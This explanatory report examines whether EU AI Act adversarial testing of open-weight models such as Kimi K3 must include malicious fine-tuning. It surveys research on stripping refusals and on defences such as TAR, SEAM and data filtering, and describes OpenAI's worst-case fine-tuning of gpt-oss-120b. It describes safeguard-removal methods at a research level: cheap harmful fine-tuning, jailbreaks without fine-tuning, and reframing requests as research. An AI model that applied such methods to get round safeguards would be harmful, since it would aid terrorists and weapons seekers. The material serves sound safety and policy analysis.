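# Whether adversarial testing of open-weight AI models must include malicious fine-tuning

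## What are open-weight models, and who must test them under the AI Act?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's V series and Moonshot AI's Kimi are well-known examples, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not release the weights of their strongest models. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers all of these models. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model behave harmfully.

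Publishing a model's weights complicates that duty because anyone with a copy can train the model further and remove its developer's protections. A test of the model as released may therefore not cover the modified version an attacker would use. Article 55 of the Act, which contains the duty, does not mention this kind of attack, so whether a developer must test for it is a question of interpretation and partly of engineering.

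### What a developer gives away with the weights

Developers build a large language model in stages. They first train it on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. After this stage, the model will continue almost any text, including a manual for poisoning people. Developers then train it on selected examples and feedback so that it answers questions, writes code and declines certain requests. It learns to decline through refusal training, in which the developer shows it harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals and penalises harmful answers, until it also refuses similar requests that were not in its training data. This training adjusts the same weights that encode the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and adds no separate mechanism for blocking requests.

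Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes so that it writes better ones. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. *Malicious fine-tuning* is fine-tuning meant to do this, to increase the model's dangerous capabilities, or both.

A company that keeps its weights private has other safeguards (measures meant to prevent harmful use) besides refusal training. Its customers reach the model through a website or a programming interface, so everything they send and receive passes through the company's machines. The company can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns across conversations, and ban accounts. If it offers fine-tuning as a service, it can inspect the training data first. When something goes wrong, it can quickly change the model for all users.

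Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from closed to open-weight in under two weeks. At its launch in mid-July 2026, people could use it only through the company's own apps and interface, though Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised the full weights by 27 July. Demand soon exceeded the company's computing capacity, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). It could do that because every user had to go through the company. The weights came out on 27 July, and *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that developers could then download, fine-tune and deploy the model themselves.

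Not everyone has the hardware to run an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (a parameter is a single weight) at about four bits each, or roughly 1.4 terabytes in total, so running the model takes a rack of specialised hardware, owned or rented. But a person who has that hardware can run K3 with no filter, no log and no account that Moonshot could close. A business that hosts the model for customers may well add filters, but an attacker will not, which leaves only the safeguards trained into the weights, and the attacker can change those too. Moonshot can publish a safer version later, but it cannot recall the copies already made.

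A licence also puts no technical obstacle in anyone's way, though its terms matter to companies with lawyers. Diogenes notes in *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release, that the model's weights have their own licence, which is more restrictive than the MIT licence covering some of the accompanying software. That is one reason to call K3 "open-weight" rather than "open-source", a distinction that has some legal significance under the AI Act.

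### Who has the duty to test

The Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough indicator, the European Commission's *General FAQ* uses a training run of 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so a company that gives its model away can still be a provider. The law firm Steptoe notes in its summary of the rules that they apply wherever the provider is based. Recital 97 of the Act lists direct download as one way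 of placing a model on the market, so a Chinese company that offers its weights to Europeans can be a provider.

Every such provider has some paperwork to do, but the testing duty applies only to providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model). Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the current text, set out in the Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Commission says this threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far, and estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros.

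A provider can contest the presumption under Article 52 by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But for most providers, the number of operations used in training determines the classification in practice.

Article 55 gives providers of models in this class four duties in addition to the general ones. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also assess and mitigate those risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Providers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they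 comply.

An open licence exempts providers of smaller models from some of these duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider need not draw up technical documentation for the authorities, or information for companies that build on the model, if the licence is free and open-source and allows access, use, modification and distribution, and if the weights and the information on architecture and usage are public. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54, which requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, has a similar exemption. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk, and Article 55 has no open-source exception. If K3 is a systemic-risk model, its provider therefore has the full set of duties whether or not K3's custom licence counts as free and open-source.

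The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, six days after the K3 weights came out. During that year its AI Office, which supervises these models, used what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under paragraph 3 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

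The Union amended the Act in the summer of 2026 but left the testing duty unchanged, though guidance written earlier may be out of date on other points. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, it delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months and rolled back nothing already in force. Article 55, which contains the testing duty, has the same wording as before in the consolidated version in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission's online edition, which flags amended passages, flags none in Articles 51 and 53. Article 111 did change, but the 2027 date for older general-purpose models stands.

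### Which open-weight models are over the line

Providers rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. They usually multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then multiply the result by six. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two when the model processes the token (one multiplication and one addition) and four when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only those active parameters.

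The research group Epoch AI searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and had found 33 by about the middle of 2025. At least three have public weights: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral's Mistral Large 2. Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates for the first two as high-precision because they come from known parameter and token counts. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 is less certain because it relies partly on the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried the benchmark method on models of known size, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the legal threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. If the estimate for Mistral Large 2 is too high by the average factor, the model falls just under the threshold. Epoch AI also lists 22 further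 models that it thinks are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out.

All three of these open-weight models came out in 2024, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. The models most relevant to the duty as it stands in late 2026 are newer than Epoch AI's list, so one has to calculate their training compute.

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training (the first, text-predicting stage), which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, is therefore not subject to the adversarial testing duty unless the Commission designates it. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's report on K2's successor, puts K3 at 104.2 billion active parameters but gives no token count. A model of that size crosses the 10^25 threshold after about 16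 trillion tokens. If Moonshot had used the same amount of text as for K2, pre-training alone would have come to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about 3 per cent below the threshold.

K3 very probably used more. The commentary describes it as a deliberate bet on scaling up pre-training, with "bigger models, more data", where other open developers had concentrated on later stages. The Act counts cumulative computation, so the total also includes the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that followed. Across training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51.2 million simulated work environments for this stage. The rule of six also leaves out some of the computation needed for long texts, so the true total is a little higher. K3 would stay under the line only if its training set were unusually small, though Moonshot alone knows the figure.

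DeepSeek V4 Pro is harder to classify. It has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, more than half as many as K3, but according to the same commentary only 49 billion are active. It would need about 34 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25, more than twice what K2 used. That is a large but plausible training set, so without a token count V4 Pro could be on either side of the threshold.

| Open-weight model | Training computation (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10^25? |
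|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision | Yes |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision | Probably |
| Kimi K3 | Passes 10^25 at about 16 trillion tokens | Rule of six, active parameters | Very probably |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Passes 10^25 at about 34 trillion tokens | Rule of six, active parameters | Unclear |
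| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Rule of six, reported tokens | No |

There is less evidence about the 2026 models from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen series and the GLM series of the Chinese company Z.ai, because Epoch AI's list predates them. The list does include two older GLM models, at 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25, and two from Mistral, so Z.ai and Mistral have probably trained at this scale before. That gives some indication of their resources but is not evidence about any particular release.

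The threshold may change, because Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it when the state of the art makes this necessary, for example after algorithmic improvements. The commentary on K3 reports that Moonshot got about 2.5 times as much out of its computation as with K2, so a given number of operations now produces a more capable model than it did in 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The outcome matters for open-weight models in particular, because if the Commission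 raised the threshold to 10^26, every model from Epoch AI's list in the table would drop out of the presumption, and K3 would need some 160 trillion training tokens to stay in. The Commission would then have to designate such models one by one if it wanted them tested.

For now the system depends on providers to count their computation honestly and to notify the Commission, as they must, when they know they are developing a model of this class. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter sent to EU leaders in November 2026. Its signatories object that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on these self-declarations, and they ask the Union to build its own capacity to check claims about computation. Outsiders can estimate K3's computation from public figures well enough that the AI Office could question its provider, but they cannot tell from DeepSeek V4 Pro's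 parameter count whether there is a duty to test that model at all.

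## Can safeguards in released weights be removed, and can a model be built to resist?

Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusals, and no defence published so far reliably prevents this. Researchers have made removal harder, but mostly on small models and against a limited range of attacks. *Tamper resistance* is the degree to which safeguards survive changes to the weights by an attacker with a stated budget. The more tamper-resistant a model is, the better a test of the released version reflects what an attacker could do.

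### How easily ordinary safeguards come off

In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of a commercial model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost a few dollars. Researchers that year also cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1 per cent for less than $200. Adam Hadley recounts both results in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

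Newer models do little better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Six kinds fine-tune the model on harmful material. Two fine-tune it on harmless material, to imitate a business that damages the safeguards by accident. The last disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

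Hossain and colleagues measured safety with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge and reasoning. They ran 40 versions of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its exam score.

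That cap excludes attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests but leave it too impaired to be much use to an attacker. When the team maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59 per cent to 18 per cent.

Even with the cap, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 under their worst attacks. Some models had weak safeguards before any tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, already scored 0.64.

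Larger models were no more resistant in the few trials the team ran. Under the same kind of attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83. Hadley adds that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal of safeguards on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. He wrote that, in July 2026, nobody outside Moonshot could say whether Kimi K3 would be more resistant.

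Hadley's own evidence concerns stripped copies that were already in circulation. He directs Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed) in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse in the organisation's catalogue. The testers asked each question once, without following up or trying to trick the model. Some prompts stated an openly harmful purpose, some gave research as the reason, and others gave no particular purpose.

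Two of the 27 models were stripped copies that third parties had made and posted on mainstream model repositories. They complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals, and another 15 per cent gave a warning followed by the requested content. The article does not give separate figures for the standard versions of the two stripped models, so it does not show exactly how much the stripping changed. It also does not report how good the two models' answers were, and Hadley acknowledges that removing refusals can degrade a model.

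The pilot also shows that safeguards are weak even when intact, so some attackers will not need to remove them. When the testers kept the technical content of a request the same but changed its stated purpose from openly harmful to research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent.

Refusals are so easy to remove because refusal training changes which requests a model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers who fine-tune a model are therefore often just removing its refusals, not teaching it anything new. A few examples can be enough for that, whereas teaching a model virology from scratch would take a great deal of text. A defender can try to make the refusals harder to train away, make attempts to remove them ruin the model, or keep the knowledge out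 of the model from the start.

### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt to harden a finished model is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The idea is to attack the model repeatedly during training and adjust it until the attacks stop working.

The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the training program simulates an attack on the current weights, in this case 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning. (In one step, the program processes a small batch of text and adjusts the weights once.) It then measures how much harmful ability the attacked version has regained, and changes the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would restore less of it. The change must also preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Tamirisa and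 colleagues ran 750 rounds for their main experiments, using different attack data as they went.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ · E[ H(A(θ)) ] + μ · K(θ)

Here A is a simulated attack and A(θ) is the weights the attacker ends up with. H is a penalty that is high when the attacked model has recovered the harmful ability, and E is the average over the attacks. K is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities, and λ and μ set the balance between the two penalties.

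The problem has two levels because A(θ) is the result of a search. The attacker starts from θ and looks for nearby weights that do well on harmful material, so the defender has to choose a θ from which that search goes badly.

An exact solution would require the developer to trace how every small change in θ carries through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate it by writing the attacked weights as θ + δ, where δ is the total change the attacker made, and treating δ as fixed. They then compute the adjustment that would reduce the penalty H at the attacked weights and apply it to the original weights.

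The choice of H mattered. Earlier work had rewarded the defender for making the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error exploded in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with an H that pushes the attacked model towards maximum uncertainty about the next word. With this H, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

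They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. These multiple-choice questions test expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The general-knowledge column leaves out the subjects closest to the one the safeguard suppresses.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | Best other defence after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
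|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, TAR kept most of its effect while the other defences lost most of theirs, even though the test attacks (26 for biosecurity, 24 for each of the other subjects) ran for 500 steps by default, about eight times as long as the simulated attacks. But TAR failed in some cases. It was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and against some attacks that made larger or smaller changes to the weights at each step than the simulated attacks had.

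TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, attempts to extract harmful answers from the protected model succeeded on average 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. The protected model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR made real progress only on suppressing knowledge, which is evidently a different problem from preserving refusals.

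### Making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, assume that an attacker can fine-tune the model, and they try to make the resulting model useless. Their method, SEAM, links the model's harmful and ordinary abilities so that training to improve the harmful ones wrecks the ordinary ones.

It relies on a basic fact about training. A model's *loss* is a measure of its error on some set of examples, and the *gradient* is the direction in which a change to the weights would increase that loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Let h be the gradient on harmful examples and b the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker's step of size η changes the weights by −ηh, and the loss on ordinary tasks then changes by approximately

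−η (h · b)

If h and b point in similar directions, h · b is positive and the attacker's step also slightly improves the model at ordinary tasks. If they point in opposing directions, h · b is negative, the two minus signs cancel, and every step towards harmful behaviour makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimise the cosine similarity of h and b, which runs from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones.

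A short attack might still do its work before the damage builds up. So Wang and colleagues add two more terms, and SEAM minimises

U + αP + βS

S is the cosine similarity. U falls as the model gets worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning to restore them and does more damage to the model in the process. P is the model's error on refusals to harmful prompts. Without this term, the model's general abilities collapsed before any attack. Minimising S exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so the method estimates them from the difference between gradients calculated at slightly shifted weights.

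The defence barely affected Llama-2-7B in normal use, lowering its average score on four general tests from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the defence on seven of fourteen categories of harm, then attacked the model with material from the other seven, at five strengths. At the strongest setting, the undefended model's harmfulness score was 77.5 per cent and its general score was still 48.9. The SEAM model's harmfulness score was zero, but the attack had also ruined the model for general use, cutting its general score to 26.6 per cent, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

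In the test with unfamiliar categories, the mildest attack left the SEAM model at 11.7 per cent harmfulness with a general score of 49.7. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 per cent while its general score stays above 30, so this attack narrowly succeeded. They report that none of the attacks in their main comparison did. The SEAM model was still far less harmful than the undefended model, which reached 27.1 per cent. Apparently the attack involved enough training to shift some answers but too little to set off the damage to the model's general performance.

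Wang and colleagues tried several attacks tailored to their defence, but they leave open what would happen if an attacker tried to preserve the model's general abilities while training it for one harmful task. They also have not tested the method on very large models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and SEAM both start from a model already trained on the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed that material before training began. They wanted a model with no prior knowledge of the subject for an attacker to recover, so that it would have to learn the subject from the attacker's data.

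Their filter worked in two stages. A keyword search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on biological threats. A small language model then separated the worrying documents from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded everything the keyword search flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set.

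O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but poorly on the biology questions from WMDP. The researchers then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. The models resisted this attack, which was more than ten times as long as the best defences applied after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either. The same kind of fine-tuning quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

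The team also tried teaching the models false biology, expecting this to make the real subject harder to learn. The false material did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions.

An attacker can get around a filter by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

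How much this matters depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That is fair for a question whose answer is in a paper's abstract. But a more capable model might help a novice apply the passage, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. Other researchers found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after they filtered out toxic text. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology, because much of the relevant skill is ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove.

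The experiment's models were also weak by commercial standards. The team stopped training them once the unfiltered one got about half of the WMDP biology questions right, and never turned them into chatbots. The result is good evidence that filtering can keep a subject out of a small model, but it doesn't show how far a frontier model could infer the missing material from the rest of its scientific training.

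### How the defences fared in other hands

Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in TamperBench, using weights published by the defences' developers. Few did noticeably better than the undefended model. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the MMLU-Pro exam before any attack, against about 0.45 for the undefended one. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that gap, and incorrect answers accounted for the rest. Few developers would release a model that had lost more than half its exam score for that much protection.

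CRL, a method that trains a model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless content, preserved the exam score. It gave some protection against accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, after which harmfulness averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence. It made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

The team then made 21 defended models of its own by applying each of seven defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while remaining useful. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, roughly the level of guessing, and malicious attacks still brought average harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

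Some of these defences work against a weaker attack. The team tried one with no more than 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data, and tuned two of the defences specifically against it. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 whatever the settings. Several of the defences had been designed for weaker attackers. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can hold its customers to such limits, but nobody can impose them on a downloaded copy.

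TamperBench tests whether models refuse, so its results do not directly contradict TAR's better results on suppressing knowledge, and they do not bear on data filtering. But there are other reasons for caution about TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because two earlier studies found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency. Drawing on several case studies, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warned against relying too heavily on durable safeguards in their current state.

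Kuo and colleagues found a simpler weakness. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacked them with well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, the SEAM model's rate of harmful answers rose from at most 2 per cent to between 73 and 96 per cent. The TAR model held up better. Its rate rose from 5 to 26 per cent on one set and from 4 to 62 per cent on another, and hardly changed on the third, where it started at 29 per cent.

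These figures favour the attacker somewhat, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the attack got a harmful answer. With ten variants chosen in advance, they achieved on average 85 per cent of the success rate they got with all 96. SEAM did poorly because its safeguard activates when someone trains the model on harmful data, and these attackers did not train it. An additional defence that Kuo and colleagues propose lowers the success rates by only 10 to 20 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which also tested a model with a self-destructive safeguard, argues that resisting harmful fine-tuning is not enough to make a model tamper-resistant.

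### How to read a claim of tamper resistance

Developers of defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of malicious fine-tuning. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best of these kinds of defences last several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Both figures can be accurate, because each holds only for the attacks, computing budget and data tested.

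*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists eight kinds of intervention that a worst-case analysis should cover, including fine-tuning, editing the weights directly, deleting some of them (pruning) and merging the model with another. It adds that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues considered only fine-tuning, and only by attackers with "reasonable" computing limits, such as 500 steps. They state these restrictions plainly, but a headline that calls the model tamper-resistant omits them.

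Even within one kind of attack, "resists all attacks tested" is a much weaker claim than "resists". Suppose 5 per cent of the settings an attacker might choose would break a safeguard. If testers try 26 settings at random, the chance that none breaks it is 0.95^26, or about 26 per cent, so a clean result would not be surprising. An attacker who then tries 40 settings, as many as Hossain and colleagues tried for each attack on each model, has a chance of at least one success of 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 per cent. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and real attackers do better by learning from their failures.

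O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at around $200, or 2 cents a step. At that rate, an attacker with $2,000 could run about 100,000 steps, ten times as many as the experiment covered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests an even lower cost, saying that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

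O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 can almost certainly run more. They think attackers may be limited more by data than by computing. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and these are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, which could be harder to assemble. If they are right, a filtered model offers more protection than the cost of computing alone suggests, at least against people without expert help. It would not offer that protection against an attacker who already has the documents, and nobody has established how much good data an attack needs.

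A result for a small model also doesn't carry over directly to a large one. Kimi K3 has about 15 times as many active parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so at the same price per unit of computation, the 10,000-step attack would cost about $3,000 on K3, plus the cost of access to machines that can hold the model. This estimate assumes the attack would need the same number of steps, but it might need far more or far fewer. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.

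## How is a malicious fine-tuning test carried out?

Results from small models carry over poorly to large ones, so a developer who wants to know what an attacker could do with a particular model has to fine-tune that model as an attacker would. The tester first chooses a harm to test for and decides how skilled and well-funded the attacker is. The tester then fine-tunes the model, evaluates what it can do, and compares its scores with a threshold. This process produces a more dangerous model, which the tester has to keep from leaking.

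OpenAI ran malicious fine-tuning tests before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and point out that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm by checking how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

The model is small by current standards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active for each token, and its training took 2.1 million processor-hours on NVIDIA H100s. If each processor performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a typical rate, training used about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is well under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, so OpenAI probably had no legal duty to run the test.

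### Choosing the harm and the attacker

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "High" level for each of the three kinds of dangerous capability it tracks, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High.

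Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model for biology and cybersecurity but not for self-improvement. They judged that the model was far from the High capability threshold for self-improvement and that a little more training was unlikely to bring it much closer, since its ordinary training had already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI tested self-improvement in the released model and in a version without refusals, but nobody measured what targeted training would add, so the study has no worst-case estimate for that category.

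The imagined attacker is technically skilled, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure computing budget in dollars. That budget is at least 5,000 times the cost of the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, which was about $200. But the attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Releasing OpenAI's weights would add little to what someone with that ability could already do.

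Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify such assumptions before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise readers cannot tell which attackers a reassuring result applies to. Zhang's profile has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description is fairly specific about technical skill and money but gives no time limit. An attacker with two years can try many more approaches than one with two months.

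The attacker OpenAI simulated also does not match the biology threshold, because the attacker is an expert in machine learning and the threshold concerns novices. One way to reconcile them is to suppose that an expert retrains the model and posts the result, and a novice downloads it. The novice then needs no computing budget for training.

### Removing the refusals

Wallace and colleagues first gave gpt-oss-120b an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0 per cent, and it kept its performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

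A tester has to remove the model's refusals before measuring dangerous capabilities, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and can hide what the model can do. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, ran into this problem when it compared a later model with its competitors. Two of the competitors, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in some of SecureBio's biology tests, yet outscored the later model on the questions they answered. Ranking the models by raw score alone would have placed these two too low.

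### Raising the model's ability in biology

For the biology version, the team trained a near-final copy of the model on the anti-refusal data and biology tasks, and let it use a web browser. Some of the biology data was public and some came from OpenAI's own collections. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols for the model to find.

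Wallace and colleagues used four main tests. The table gives ranges because the published text gives most results relative to the scores of human experts with PhDs in relevant subjects. On the multiple-choice test, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, and the experts' most common answers scored 80 per cent.

| Biology test | Expert score | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Compared with o3 |
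|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | 0%, because it refused | Above 20% | Lower |
| Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% and 80% | Between the two | Between the two | About equal |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 54% (median expert 42%) | Below 42% | Below 42% | Lower |
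| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below 36.4% | Below 36.4% | Lower |

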